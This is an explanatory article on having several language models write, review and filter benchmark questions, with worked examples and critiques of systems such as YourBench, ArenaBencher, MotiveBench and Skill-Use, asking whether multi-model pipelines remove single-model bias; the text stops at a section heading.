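# Using Several AI Models to Write and Review Test Questions, and Whether This Removes Single-Model Bias

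## How models write and review test questions, and what bias means here

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions that researchers use to compare language models. An item is one question together with its answer key (the answer that the test counts as correct) and any answer options or scoring rubric. People used to write items or borrow them from school and professional examinations. Many benchmark builders now have language models write items. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 31.2% took at least some of their items from a language model.

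A model that writes items is a generator, and a model that takes the finished test is an answerer. If a single generator writes a whole test, its errors and habits can affect every item. Some builders therefore use several models, often from different developers, and have some write the drafts while others score, challenge and revise them. They hope to get fewer bad questions and a test free of any one model's bias. A procedure can remove bad questions without removing the bias, so each of these results needs separate evidence.

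### Why builders turned to model-written tests

The most obvious reason to have models write test questions is cost. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, built a system named BenchMaker that produces a multiple-choice item for half a US cent in about 23 seconds. Human labour costs far more. For SWE-bench Verified, a 2024 set of 500 programming problems, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 existing candidates. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, in which at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed. They still found material flaws in 59.4% of these problems, which means at least about 16% of the full set was flawed.

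Tests also become less useful as they age. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the leading models score so close together, near the highest score yet reached, that the test can no longer rank them reliably. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap vanishes. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which corresponds to a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. Among benchmarks less than two years old, the share was already 42.9%. The exact count depends on a cautious assumption in the formula, which treats a test of 10,000 items as if it had 100. Without that assumption, most benchmarks move into a different band of the index, but their order hardly changes.

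It is unclear whether model-written tests last any longer. Fully synthetic benchmarks showed little saturation in the same data, but they were also recent, and expert-curated benchmarks held up better than others of similar age. A generator can, however, produce replacement tests quickly.

Published questions also leak into the text on which developers train new models, so a model can recall an answer instead of working it out. OpenAI found that, for some SWE-bench Verified problems, every leading model it tested could reproduce either the original human-written fix or word-for-word details of the problem statement, and the company stopped reporting scores on the set. A newly generated question has no published copy to leak, but the model that wrote it may have drawn on test questions it had memorised. Bean and colleagues advise builders to check model-written questions for contamination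 too.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give two more reasons in *Silencer* for using models to write test questions. Developers want tests for increasingly specific tasks, and people find it hard to write questions that challenge a model as capable as they are.

### From first draft to finished item

Systems differ in detail, but the general procedure runs in this order:

1. A generator drafts items from a description of the ability to test, often with source documents or sample items to work from.
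2. A reviewer, meaning a model that scores or criticises an item before it enters the test, examines each draft.
3. The generator or another model revises the draft to meet the criticism.
4. A filter drops duplicates, items that every answerer gets right, and items whose key the models dispute.
5. People check some or all of what is left.

Take an invented item for a test of reasoning about rates. The generator's first draft reads:

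> A tank holds 600 litres. Pump A fills it in 3 hours and pump B empties it in 6 hours. How long does it take to fill the tank? Options: 2, 3, 6 or 9 hours. Key: 2 hours.

The reviewer objects that nothing in the question settles whether pump B is running. With A alone the answer is 3 hours, and with both pumps it is 6. The key fits neither reading; it comes from adding the two rates, as if B were filling the tank as well. The generator rewrites the item:

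> Pump A alone fills an empty 600-litre tank in 3 hours. Pump B alone empties the full tank in 6 hours. Both work at a steady rate. If both start together on an empty tank, when is it full? Options: after 2 hours; after 3 hours; after 9 hours; after 6 hours, because B removes half of what A adds. Key: after 6 hours.

The question now has one answer, and the key gives it. But the filter includes a check in which the builder shows several answerers the options without the question, and most of them choose the last option, the only one that includes a reason. The builder removes the reason, and the item passes. A person then checks the arithmetic (A adds 200 litres an hour and B removes 100, so the tank gains 100) and decides whether the exercise is useful in a reasoning test, given that models have been trained on many textbooks that contain it.

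A wrong item has an incorrect key, or a question that is ambiguous or unanswerable, and the first draft had both problems. The revision was a shallow item, which an answerer can get right without the ability that the builder wants to test. Careful solving exposes a wrong key but not a shallow item, because a shallow item looks sound to a careful solver. To detect one, the builder has to look for other ways to reach the key, such as clues in the options or recall from memory.

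Faulty test items are common. In 35.5% of the problems that OpenAI audited, the automatic checks accepted only one particular way of writing the solution. One check required a function called `get_annotation` that the problem description never mentioned, so correct programs failed. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025), a study of data science courses, reports that teachers typically had to request at least 15 quiz questions to get 5 good ones. One rejected question had no correct answer among its options.

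BenchMaker uses a single model for most of the procedure. The model writes the question, a line of reasoning, the options and the key, checks each part as it goes, and starts again if it finds an error. It then answers its own question several times. If the majority answer differs from the key, the model compares the two lines of reasoning and picks one. This would probably catch the error in the pump draft if the model usually gets such sums right. A model that always adds the rates would confirm its own mistake, which is the main reason to add a second model.

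Yuan and colleagues also use the disagreement between the repeated answers and the key as a measure of difficulty. On a language-understanding task, this measure correlated at 0.415 with how often other models failed the item, compared with 0.021 for the difficulty level that the builders had requested in the prompt. But a wrong key also produces disagreement, so a builder who keeps the items that score as hardest may be collecting items with wrong keys. Reviewers can also underrate sound items that are hard. When the same researchers had a model grade items from MATH, a respected human-written set of mathematics problems, it rated the harder ones as less sound. The researchers attribute this to the model's longer analyses of hard items, which they say leave more room for mistakes.

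### Three meanings of single-model bias

Single-model bias is any distortion in a test that arises because a single model made it. It includes several effects that can occur separately.

Self-bias is the part of the bias that raises a model's score on a test it wrote or graded. A raw score cannot reveal it, because tests differ in difficulty. *Silencer* (Yuan and colleagues) therefore divides a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test, then subtracts the same ratio for a human-written test. Suppose a model scores 80% on its own test, where the reference models average 64%, and 60% on a human-written test, where they also average 60%. The ratios are 1.25 and 1.00, so the self-bias is 0.25. Average self-bias was positive on the first two tasks tested. Wrong answer keys contributed most, because a model that makes a mistake while writing the key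 tends to repeat it while taking the test. Familiar topics and phrasing contributed less. The measure understates self-bias if the model saw the human-written test in training, because that raises its ratio on that test. The result can even be negative.

The advantage may also extend to the generator's whole model family, meaning models from one developer that share training data and methods. The evidence is mixed. In *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026), three generators wrote 560 questions each, and after adjustment for question difficulty, no family did significantly better on its own questions. The ranking of the answerers was almost the same whichever model had written the questions. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a test of models that operate software tools, reports an average own-family advantage of only 0.5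 points, but individual models varied widely. GLM-5.1 solved 71.9% of the tasks from its own family in all three attempts and 46.4% of the rest, which put it clearly ahead of the third-placed model, while two other models did 18 to 19 points worse on their own family's tasks. These gaps are not adjusted for task difficulty, which may explain part of them. Still, a test builder who reports only the average could miss a distortion large enough to change the order of the top models.

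Family advantage can arise in grading as well as in writing. *Play Favorites* (2025) studies judges, which are models that grade answers or decide disputes, and estimates family advantage separately from self-bias. It finds that some judges favour their own answers while others mark them down.

The remaining sense of "single-model bias" is a narrow range of topics and style, which may not favour any answerer. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) found that tasks asking the student to compute something made up about 49% of human-written mathematics problems and 81% of those that models wrote when simply asked. A test with that mix measures mathematical ability poorly for every answerer, including those unrelated to the generator. *Characterising LLM-Generated Competency Questions* (2026) studies questions that help designers plan a structured database for a field. It describes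 GPT's output as clustered around a few core topics and concludes that one model alone may not cover a subject. Asking for variety does not fully fix this. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found that each model's texts stayed recognisably alike even under explicit diversity controls, and that this likeness raised the model's own score. A narrow style can therefore contribute to self-bias, though the two are distinct.

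### Shared bias

These are all ways in which one model differs from others, and a builder can dilute them by mixing generators. Shared bias is an error or preference that most models have in common. Suppose generator *i* distorts an answerer's score by *c* + *d*ᵢ, where *c* is the same for every generator and the *d*ᵢ differ and tend to cancel out. As more generators contribute equally to a test, the average of the *d*ᵢ shrinks towards zero, but *c* stays the same.

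*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. If such a panel checked answer keys, it would approve some wrong keys by a comfortable majority, and the test would then mark correct answers as wrong. Models from different developers can also make the same mistakes, as Kim, Garg and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and Gorbett, Shaham and Jana found in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026).

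It is less certain whether models also share a narrow range of ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended requests. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all have come from one model if each model had its own distinct way of answering. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reply that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request. Some similarity remained in their stricter comparison, and they leave open whether the effect is real. They also found that prompting reliably increases variety, which is encouraging for test builders.

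### An early audit

Several of these faults turned up in one of the first large model-written tests. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, published in 2022 by Perez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, includes about 24,500 multiple-choice items on 16 tendencies that might make an AI system risky, such as a wish for power. The key marks the answer that reveals the tendency. People wrote about a third of the items, and models wrote the rest with spot checks by crowd workers, so the human-written and model-written items can be compared directly.

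Researchers who audited it in 2024 first gave the human-written and model-written items to two models. If the items measured the same tendency, the answers should have matched. They differed by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku, and over four repeated runs the difference was statistically significant in at least 14 of the 16 categories. In the most extreme case, Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written items and 88% of the model-written ones. The 88% figure may be unreliable, because the researchers also found inverted answer keys in the power-seeking category, and an inverted key would turn 12% into 88%.

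The auditors then converted the power-seeking items into numerical representations of their meaning, and a simple classifier distinguished the human-written items from the model-written ones with 99% accuracy. Reading the items by hand, they found options labelled as correct, missing questions, and identical items that appeared ten times or more. To find items that could not measure a tendency, they asked a model to give the best and then the worst possible answer, and flagged the items where its choice did not change. New items from more capable generators cut the gap in answers to 2 or 3 points, but only after the auditors supplied topics from the human-written items. This suggests that much of the original gap came from the questions' topics.

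The auditors also had GPT-4o mini grade quality on a ten-point scale, and model-written items averaged 8.1 while human-written ones averaged 7.2. They chose a grader from outside the generator's family to avoid favouritism, and their own spot checks agreed with its grades. Neither precaution rules out the possibility that many models share a preference for model-written prose. The human-written items also had real faults, so they were not a gold standard.

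Builders usually defend a generated test by showing that it agrees with a human-written one. For instance, BenchMaker's scores for 12 models correlated at 0.967 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning. A correlation that high shows that the two tests spread the models out in nearly the same way and so probably measure something in common, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) discusses as convergent validity. It does not show that the tests measure the ability named in the title, which would also require lower correlations with tests of other abilities. Nor does it show that the answer keys are right or that the model that wrote the questions got a fair score, because one inflated score among twelve barely changes the correlation and a fault common to both tests can even raise it.

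## YourBench and ArenaBencher: several models write or select the questions

A builder who distrusts any single generator can have many models write questions and pool the results. *YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) presents a free tool that does this from any set of documents. A builder can also use one generator and choose which of its questions to keep based on which ones several other models get wrong. *ARENABENCHER* (Liu, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) selects questions this way to make old benchmarks difficult again.

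### From documents to questions

YourBench first converts web pages, PDFs and Word files into plain formatted text, and a vision model adds a description of each image. The software then splits the text into passages by comparing the embeddings of neighbouring sentences, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Once a passage reaches a minimum length, a new one starts where the topic shifts or where the passage would become too long. The software also joins randomly chosen passages so that some questions can require facts from several places. Finally, DeepSeek-V3 writes a summary of the whole document. Every generator receives this summary, so they all receive the same model's selection of what is important.

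Each generator receives the summary, a passage, and instructions about question types and difficulty. It returns questions, answers and exact quotations from the passage that support each answer. The generators work separately, and YourBench pools all their output. The prompt instructs each generator to decide how many questions a passage deserves, with no quotas, so a model that writes more questions gets a larger share of the test. *Silencer*, by contrast, weights its generators by their estimated bias. Shashidhar and colleagues expect pooling to reduce the biases of individual models.

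A program then scores how closely each quotation matches some stretch of the passage, averages the scores for the item, and keeps the item if the average is above 85 out of 100. This removes invented quotations, but a genuine quotation may still not support the answer. In one case, a generator correctly answered that a woman in a news report had four children, but quoted the next sentence, which is about her optimism. Another generator wrote that a child's death at a day-care centre had played a significant role in the opposition to a bill, but quoted a passage that describes only the death. Human annotators rejected both items, which the program could not have done because both quotations are in the source.

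The last step removes duplicates. YourBench groups questions whose embeddings are more than 0.9 similar, keeps one from each group, and gives it a weight equal to the size of the group. If five generators each write a question about the date of the same treaty, one question remains and counts five times. This is meant to let important facts keep the weight they had in the full pool. But generators may also write similar questions because language models tend to produce that sort of question, and then the weighting preserves a shared bias. The weighting can also give extra weight to a question that a single generator repeats, since it counts similar questions regardless of which model wrote them.

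### Validity and variety by generator

The researchers ran 26 generators from seven model families on documents published after 1 March 2025, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Twenty annotators then judged a sample of 2,000 questions, with three annotators per question. A question counted as valid if at least two of the three found it clear, sensible and answerable from the passage and its citations. About 85% of the questions that had passed the filters were valid.

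The researchers also measured how varied each generator's questions were, based on how much they differed in meaning and how evenly they covered different topics. Each generator's variety score is relative to the others.

| Generator | Valid questions | Variety (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 mini | 96% | 0.26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91% | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81% | 0.93 |

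o3 mini had the highest validity of all the generators and the lowest variety. A builder who picked a generator on validity alone would therefore get a narrow test. DeepSeek V3 did well on both measures, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

The 85% figure does not measure how many answer keys are correct. The criteria do not explicitly require a correct key, and the item about the four children failed although its key was right. Shashidhar and colleagues also report results for each generator separately. They do not compare the variety of a mixed pool with that of the best single generator, or measure whether the models score higher on their own questions. Their data show that generators differ, which is necessary for pooling to help, but the study does not test how pooling affects bias.

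### Replicating MMLU

The main evidence for YourBench is a comparison with MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. YourBench used a few Wikipedia pages per subject to write new questions in seven areas (astronomy, social science, virology, world religions, international law, nutrition and anatomy). Each area took less than five minutes and cost less than $2. Eight models answered both the new and the original questions. Their average scores across the seven areas ranked them in the same order on both versions, a Spearman rank correlation of 1.00.

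The perfect correlation is unlikely to be luck, because eight models can be ranked in 40,320 orders. But most of these models were easy to rank. They ranged from a small 2023 model that averaged 43% on the new questions to a large 2024 model that averaged 73%, and almost any test of general knowledge would put those two in the same order. The models in second, third and fourth place averaged 69.89%, 69.59% and 69.35%. The published standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 0.9 points in each average, so another batch of questions could easily reorder them. The correlation is also perfect only with averages recalculated from the subject scores. The averages printed in the paper do not match those scores and give a correlation of 0.93.

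Eight models are also a small sample. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the average scores was 0.96, and with eight independent models the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.81 to 0.99. These eight are not very independent, since four are Qwen models and four are Llama models. The paper does not say which models wrote the new questions, so readers cannot check whether any of the eight is related to one of them.

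Agreement was much weaker for scores on individual subjects than for average scores. Across all 56 combinations of model and subject, the rank correlation was only 0.30, partly because some subjects became harder and others easier. Seven of the eight models scored higher on the new virology and anatomy questions than on the originals, although Shashidhar and colleagues describe the new questions as consistently harder.

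The social science results are stranger, because seven of the eight models scored between 46% and 52% on the new questions, compared with 80% to 92% on MMLU. Scores this low and close together could come from questions about obscure details or from many wrong answer keys. The rank correlation cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### How ArenaBencher selects questions

ArenaBencher starts from an existing benchmark and replaces its items one at a time:

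1. GPT-4o describes the ability that the original item tests.
2. GPT-4o writes five new versions, each with a key.
3. GPT-4o checks the new versions and discards any that have a wrong key or test something else.
4. Three models, drawn from a pool of six, attempt the remaining versions. The software gives each version a score equal to the average loss of the three models, where loss is a number that rises as a model does worse.
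5. The three versions with the highest average loss go into the next prompt as examples. After three rounds, the version with the highest average loss enters the new benchmark.

The number of filter models is the square root of the pool size, rounded up. The software tracks how often it has used each model, so that all six have about the same influence on the test.

Liu and colleagues argue that earlier methods often tuned questions against a single model, and that a question that one model gets wrong may be trivial for others. Suppose one version of a question gives three models losses of 9, 1 and 1, while another gives them 5, 5 and 4. A builder who uses only the first model would choose the first version, which is easy for the other two. A builder who averages the losses of all three would choose the second (4.7 against 3.7). But averaging can still favor a question that is hard for only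 one model. If the first model's loss on the first version were 15 instead of 9, that version would average 5.7 and be chosen.

The researchers tested the method on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse. They compared selection by three models with selection by one. These are the percentages of correct answers on GSM8K:

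| Model | Original items | Selected by one model | Selected by three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | 90.1 | 63.7 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.8 | 63.7 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 78.3 | 43.7 | 38.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.1 | 41.3 | 26.4 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 52.2 | 46.2 | 39.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.4 | 22.1 | 12.9 |

Selection by three models made the test harder for all six models in all three domains. This fits the argument that shared failures identify questions that are hard for models in general. But the comparison doesn't test that argument cleanly, because the one-model version rotated through the pool and so never produced a test tuned against one fixed model. Each model also helped to select about half the items in the three-model version but only about a sixth in the one-model version, which may explain part of the larger drop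 in scores. Results for models outside the pool could separate these explanations, but the researchers tested only the six models that had selected the questions.

A harder test also does not necessarily distinguish models better. The researchers measure separability as the average distance of the models' scores from their mean. With three filter models, separability fell in all three domains, for example from 15.2 to 12.2 points on GSM8K, although the abstract reports an improvement. Their fairness measure rose, but they define it as 100 minus separability, so improving one always worsens the other. The models' ranking also changed, with Mistral-7B moving from fifth to third on GSM8K.

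As in BenchMaker, the model that wrote the question also checks it, which weakens the verification step. Liu and colleagues show a rewritten speed-and-distance problem that GPT-4o approved even though it lacks the time limit needed to solve it. GPT-4o's decision is also final, whereas reviewers in some other systems send faulty questions back for revision. Still, three people checked 100 of the new GSM8K items and found 96 correct. Given the sample size, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%, and the researchers did no such check in the other two domains.

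GPT-4o still writes all the questions. Using several models to select them can reduce the influence of any one answering model's weaknesses, but it cannot add topics or phrasings that GPT-4o never produced.

### Hard questions and wrong keys

Selecting the items that models get wrong has the same problem as BenchMaker's measure of difficulty, because an item with a wrong key looks like a hard one. Suppose a builder has 1,000 draft items, of which 50 have wrong keys. If the filter models answer those 50 correctly, they are marked wrong on all of them, and the filter keeps all 50. If the models also get a fifth of the 950 sound items wrong, the filter keeps another 190, and the share of wrong keys rises from 5% of the drafts to 21% of the test. With better filter models that get only a twentieth of the sound items wrong, about half of the test would have wrong keys. This calculation is somewhat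 pessimistic, since models sometimes make the same mistake as the key, and the filter drops those items. ArenaBencher's low error rate on GSM8K may be partly due to its small filter models, which get many sound questions wrong.

The problem also affects tests that people write. In *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test of 899 expert-written items in 261 fields. They kept an item for review only if at least three of five leading models answered it incorrectly. Two experts then reviewed each remaining item, three judge models voted on it, and flagged items went through another round of correction.

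In the main phase of the project, when the better of the two reviewers could earn a bonus, the experts revised or rejected 58% of the items they saw. Many of the faults probably concerned sources or format, and there is no comparison with items that had skipped the filter, so this figure does not show how much the filter raised the share of faulty items. Later audits found problems in 3.4% of the items that both experts had approved. Jin and colleagues also cite an audit of Humanity's Last Exam, which found that about 29% of the test's biology and chemistry items conflicted with the published literature. They blame the combination of quick, flat-rate review and a reward for contributors who wrote questions that models could not answer.

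Despite these checks, one of Jin and colleagues' sample items seems to have a wrong key. The task is to calculate how many ionising photons a star emits per second, using a supplied formula that takes the temperature of the surrounding gas in kelvins. The usual version of this formula takes the temperature in units of 10,000 kelvins, so the printed one gives a result about 60 times too low. The key follows the printed version, and none of the ten options matches the corrected result. A model that corrected the mistake would have counted towards the three failures the item needed.

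### A handicap for the filter models

Selecting questions because models fail them can distort the ranking even if every answer key is right. For example, five filter models of equal ability might answer 32 sound questions, with each possible pattern of right and wrong answers among the five occurring exactly once. Each model would then answer 16 questions correctly, or 50%.

The Noah's Ark rule keeps the 16 questions that at least three of the five models miss. Three models miss ten of these questions, four miss another five, and all five miss the last one. The models gave 25 correct answers to these questions (two on each of the ten and one on each of the five), or five per model, so each filter model scores 5 out of 16, or 31%. A sixth model of the same ability, whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs, would average 8 out of 16, or 50%, so the test shows a 19-point gap between equally good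 models.

Using more filter models reduces this handicap but doesn't remove it. By the same reasoning, a single filter model would score 0% and an outsider 50%. With three filter models and a rule that two must fail, each filter model would score 25% and an outsider 50%. Real models share many of their mistakes, so an outsider would lose points too and the gap would be smaller. An outsider from the same family as a filter model would probably lose more than an unrelated one, which is the opposite of the family advantage people usually worry about.

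Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their filter ties the test's difficulty to the five models they used, and they plan to refresh the test once a model scores above 70%. That would restore its difficulty, but the models in the new filter would have the same handicap. ArenaBencher's balanced sampling spreads the handicap across its six models, which makes comparisons among them fairer, but a seventh model would still have an advantage over all of them. A builder can avoid the problem by leaving the filter models out of the published ranking.

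## MotiveBench and Skill-Use: reviewers send questions back for revision

Reviewers who send drafts back for revision can save nearly right questions that a filter would drop. *MotiveBench* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025) used this method to write 600 questions about human motives. *Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a harsher procedure for a test of AI agents, in which reviewers try to show that a task does not measure what it should.

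### Three reviewers and up to five rounds

MotiveBench has 200 short scenarios about a person, with three questions on each. One asks why the person did something, one asks what the person will do next, and one asks for both the motive and the action. Each question has six options. The scenarios come from invented character descriptions, Amazon reviews and blog posts. The procedure runs as follows:

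1. A generator turns a scenario into three questions. It must supply one right answer and five wrong options that relate to details in the text, and explain why each option is right or wrong.
2. Three reviewers comment on the draft. One looks at its logic, one at the answer key and one at its difficulty.
3. The software combines the comments and returns them for revision.
4. The loop ends when the reviewers have no more suggestions, or after five rounds.
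5. Strong models answer the questions, and the researchers use the results to choose a balanced mix of easy, medium and hard ones.

The last step was necessary because the researchers found it hard to control difficulty while the models were writing, even with a reviewer assigned to difficulty. BenchMaker had the same problem.

All three reviewers use the same prompt, which tells the model to act as a strict psychologist and sociologist and lists eight points to check. For example, the scenario should contain enough information to determine the answer without stating it, and the wrong options should be tempting. Each reviewer concentrates on different points and writes one paragraph of suggestions. No reviewer can reject a question. The revising model decides which suggestions to adopt, and Yong and colleagues do not describe a rule for discarding a question that still draws objections after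 the fifth round.

The instructions also conflict. Reviewers check that a question has enough misleading detail, and the revising model may not delete details that support a wrong option. But in a question about motives, a tempting wrong option is often another plausible motive. In one item, a country musician with close ties to her community is touring barbecue restaurants in Texas and cooking with the local chefs. The correct answer, according to the key, is that she will write a ballad about the experience to deepen those ties. GPT-4o chose a concert to raise money for local causes. Yong and colleagues treat this as weak reasoning because the scenario doesn't mention fundraising, but some readers might accept either answer.

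A reviewer could have found the error in the pump problem by doing the arithmetic, but here the right answer is whatever most people would choose, which a model checking the key can only guess.

### What people still had to correct

When the models had finished, the researchers reviewed and revised every question by hand. At about six minutes each, 600 questions would take 60 hours. They found logical and factual errors, and some questions whose answers people did not clearly agree on. They do not report how many questions they changed, or how often they changed the answer key, so readers cannot tell how much the model reviewers had achieved. The researchers propose training a model on their corrections, which suggests that they kept a record of the changes and could count them.

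Fifteen annotators then checked the revised questions. Five people judged each question by dividing six points among the options, and the option with the most points became the consensus answer. This answer matched the key on 93.00% of the questions and differed on the other 42. Those 42 disagreements remained after review by both the models and the researchers. The researchers used the annotations to correct the remaining problems, so the 93% does not measure the accuracy of the final test. It also does not measure the success rate of model review, because people had already revised all the questions.

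The annotators also disagreed fairly often. At least four of the five agreed on 82.50% of the questions, so on the other 105, at least two differed from the most common answer. If agreement here means choosing the same option, the average annotator matched the most common answer at most 92.6% of the time.

GPT-4o matched the final key on about 93.0% of individual questions. Its headline score is lower, at 80.89%, because a scenario counts as correct only if the model gets all three of its questions right. Yong and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o falls short of human-level reasoning, but they give no score for individual people under the same rule, and an average person might do no better. The final corrections may have made some questions clearer, which would raise the human score, but the reported results do not establish that people outperform GPT-4o.

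### The masked-skill check

In Han and colleagues' test, a skill is a document of instructions for an AI agent on how to do a certain kind of job and what to avoid. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools. At first the agent gets only the skill's name and a short description, and it has to decide whether to open the full document. The test has 79 skills and 177 tasks. Automatic checks, or a judge model where no reliable automatic check exists, compare the agent's actions and files with requirements taken from the skill.

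A task is shallow if a capable agent would follow the prescribed procedure without reading the skill. For example, a skill might tell the agent to limit each user of a web service to a specific number of requests. Many models would add some limit without being told to, perhaps one for each IP address. A rubric that requires the skill's exact per-user limit would therefore give much better evidence that the agent used the skill than one that rewards any limit.

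The masked-skill check is meant to find shallow requirements. The researchers hide the skill and ask whether a strong model would do the same thing from the task description and common practice alone. If it would, they drop the requirement. Showing answerers the options without the question, as in the pump example, works on the same principle.

Han and colleagues apply the check once when they choose skills and again to each requirement of each task. At the first stage, they started with about 400 documents that had already passed an automatic screen for detailed rules, and kept only 80 to 150. Most of the rejected documents had no requirement specific enough to pass the check.

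At least part of the check is a prediction about what a model would do. The guideline for choosing skills calls it a "masked-test prediction", and the model that settles disputes about tasks is given the skill's text and told to consider what it would do without the skill. It may misjudge how obvious the procedure is because it has just read it. Running an agent without the skill's text would be a more reliable test.

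### Two model families must agree

After the masked-skill check, models from different families adversarially review every task and its rubric. One reviewer proposes revisions, another attacks the task, and a separate model called the aggregator settles disputes. At least two reviewers from different families must confirm that each skill-specific requirement is hard to meet without reading the skill. If any reviewer finds a credible way to reach the same behaviour without the skill, the researchers give the requirement less weight or rebuild the task. They discard tasks they cannot repair.

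How much a second model family helps depends on whether the two families make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer overlooks 30% of shallow requirements. Both will overlook 9% if their mistakes are independent, and 30% if they overlook the same ones. Models from different developers share many errors, so the true figure is probably in between.

Skill-Use's reviewer prompt is much more specific than MotiveBench's. For each claimed requirement, the reviewer has to state what a model would do without the skill and what the skill demands. It also checks whether the task description reveals the procedure, whether the files are real, and whether the agent's actions will leave evidence that a program or judge can check. It marks each area as a pass, a warning or a failure, quotes the task as evidence, and proposes an exact change for every fault.

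The aggregator then turns the discussion into a list of edits. It has to record disagreements along with the arguments on each side, and it treats objections that survive several rounds as consensus. It also decides whether to keep, remove, revise, merge or downgrade each requirement in the rubric.

Han and colleagues also print a prompt for an attacker at the earlier stage of choosing skills. This model must come from a different developer than the model that drafted the requirements, and it must reason like an engineer who has never read the skill. It tries to refute each requirement and then scores the skill out of five. A score of at least 4 means acceptance, between 3 and 4 revision, and below 3 rejection. For the later reviews of tasks and rubrics, the researchers describe an attacker but print prompts only for a reviewer and an aggregator, so it is unclear how adversarial those reviews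 were.

A separate aggregator avoids one weakness of MotiveBench, where the revising model can ignore the reviewers' comments. But the aggregator is also a single model with a lot of influence over the final wording, and using several model families as reviewers does not remove the aggregator's biases.

The two projects also stop revising for different reasons. MotiveBench stops when its reviewers have no more suggestions, which could mean that the question is good or that the reviewers have missed something. Han and colleagues revise their written guidelines as well as the tasks. They apply a draft guideline to a batch, add or sharpen a rule for each fault they find, and repeat with new batches until an audit finds nothing new. They then regenerate the affected tasks and rubrics.

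Several of the faults they list would have been hard to find just by reading the task:

- One task named a file location that did not exist when the agent ran, so every model failed at its first step.
- Another left a reference solution among the input files, and models could copy it without opening the skill.
- Some judges gave credit to agents that had described the required output but never produced it.
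- One automatic check took so long on a long record that the scoring program hung.

The researchers therefore test each automatic check on one successful and one failed run before releasing a task. For technical faults, at least, this is probably more useful than another opinion about whether the check looks right.

### Requirements that agents met without the skill

The published results allow a rough test of the masked-skill check. For each model, Han and colleagues report how often it opened the skill, its average score over all runs, and its average over the runs in which it opened the skill. We can calculate the average for the remaining runs from these figures. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened the skill in 32.4% of runs. It met 58.8% of the required steps in those runs and 43.9% overall, so it must have met about (43.9 − 0.324 × 58.8) / 0.676 = 37% when it did not open the skill.

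These figures are for the four models that most often left the skill unopened when run in Claude Code, one of the study's two agent programs. All numbers are percentages, and the columns marked "unopened" are estimates.

| Model | Opened the skill | Required steps met, opened | Required steps met, unopened | Prohibitions respected, opened | Prohibitions respected, unopened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
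| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32 | 59 | 37 | 70 | 64 |
| GLM-5.1 | 32 | 64 | 37 | 63 | 64 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 34 | 58 | 38 | 46 | 64 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 45 | 59 | 38 | 65 | 60 |

The models met roughly 20 to 27 percentage points more of the required steps when they opened the skill document, which suggests that many of the requirements depend on it. But the models still met more than a third of the steps without opening it. If the check had removed every shallow requirement, that figure should have been much lower.

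The prohibitions look even weaker. Opening the skill made little difference for three of the models, and Kimi-K2.6 respected far fewer prohibitions when it had opened the skill. One likely reason is that an agent can respect a prohibition by accident. If a skill forbids a shortcut with a particular tool, an agent that never uses the tool will pass.

These estimates are rough. They assume that the averages cover the same set of runs, and the tasks on which a model opened the skill may differ in difficulty from the others. The reviewers may also have noticed some of the easy requirements and given them less weight. The overall score limits the effect of easy requirements by giving an agent no credit unless it opens the skill, but an agent that opens it still gets credit for things it would have done anyway.

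A better test would take fairly little extra work. For another experiment, Han and colleagues ran the same models on the same tasks with no skills available, but they report only how well the agents completed the tasks. Scoring those runs against the skill requirements would show directly which requirements an agent can meet without the skill.

The human audit does not settle the matter either. Five annotators examined one task for each of the 79 skills, leaving 98 tasks unaudited. They judged whether an agent had met each requirement, and flagged as shallow any that an agent could meet without the skill. On 100 sampled requirements, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, was 0.65. Chance alone would produce about 60% agreement, and the annotators closed 65% of the gap between that and perfect agreement. This shows that people can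 apply the rubric fairly consistently. The number of requirements they flagged as shallow would be more informative, but the researchers do not report it.

### No comparison with a single model

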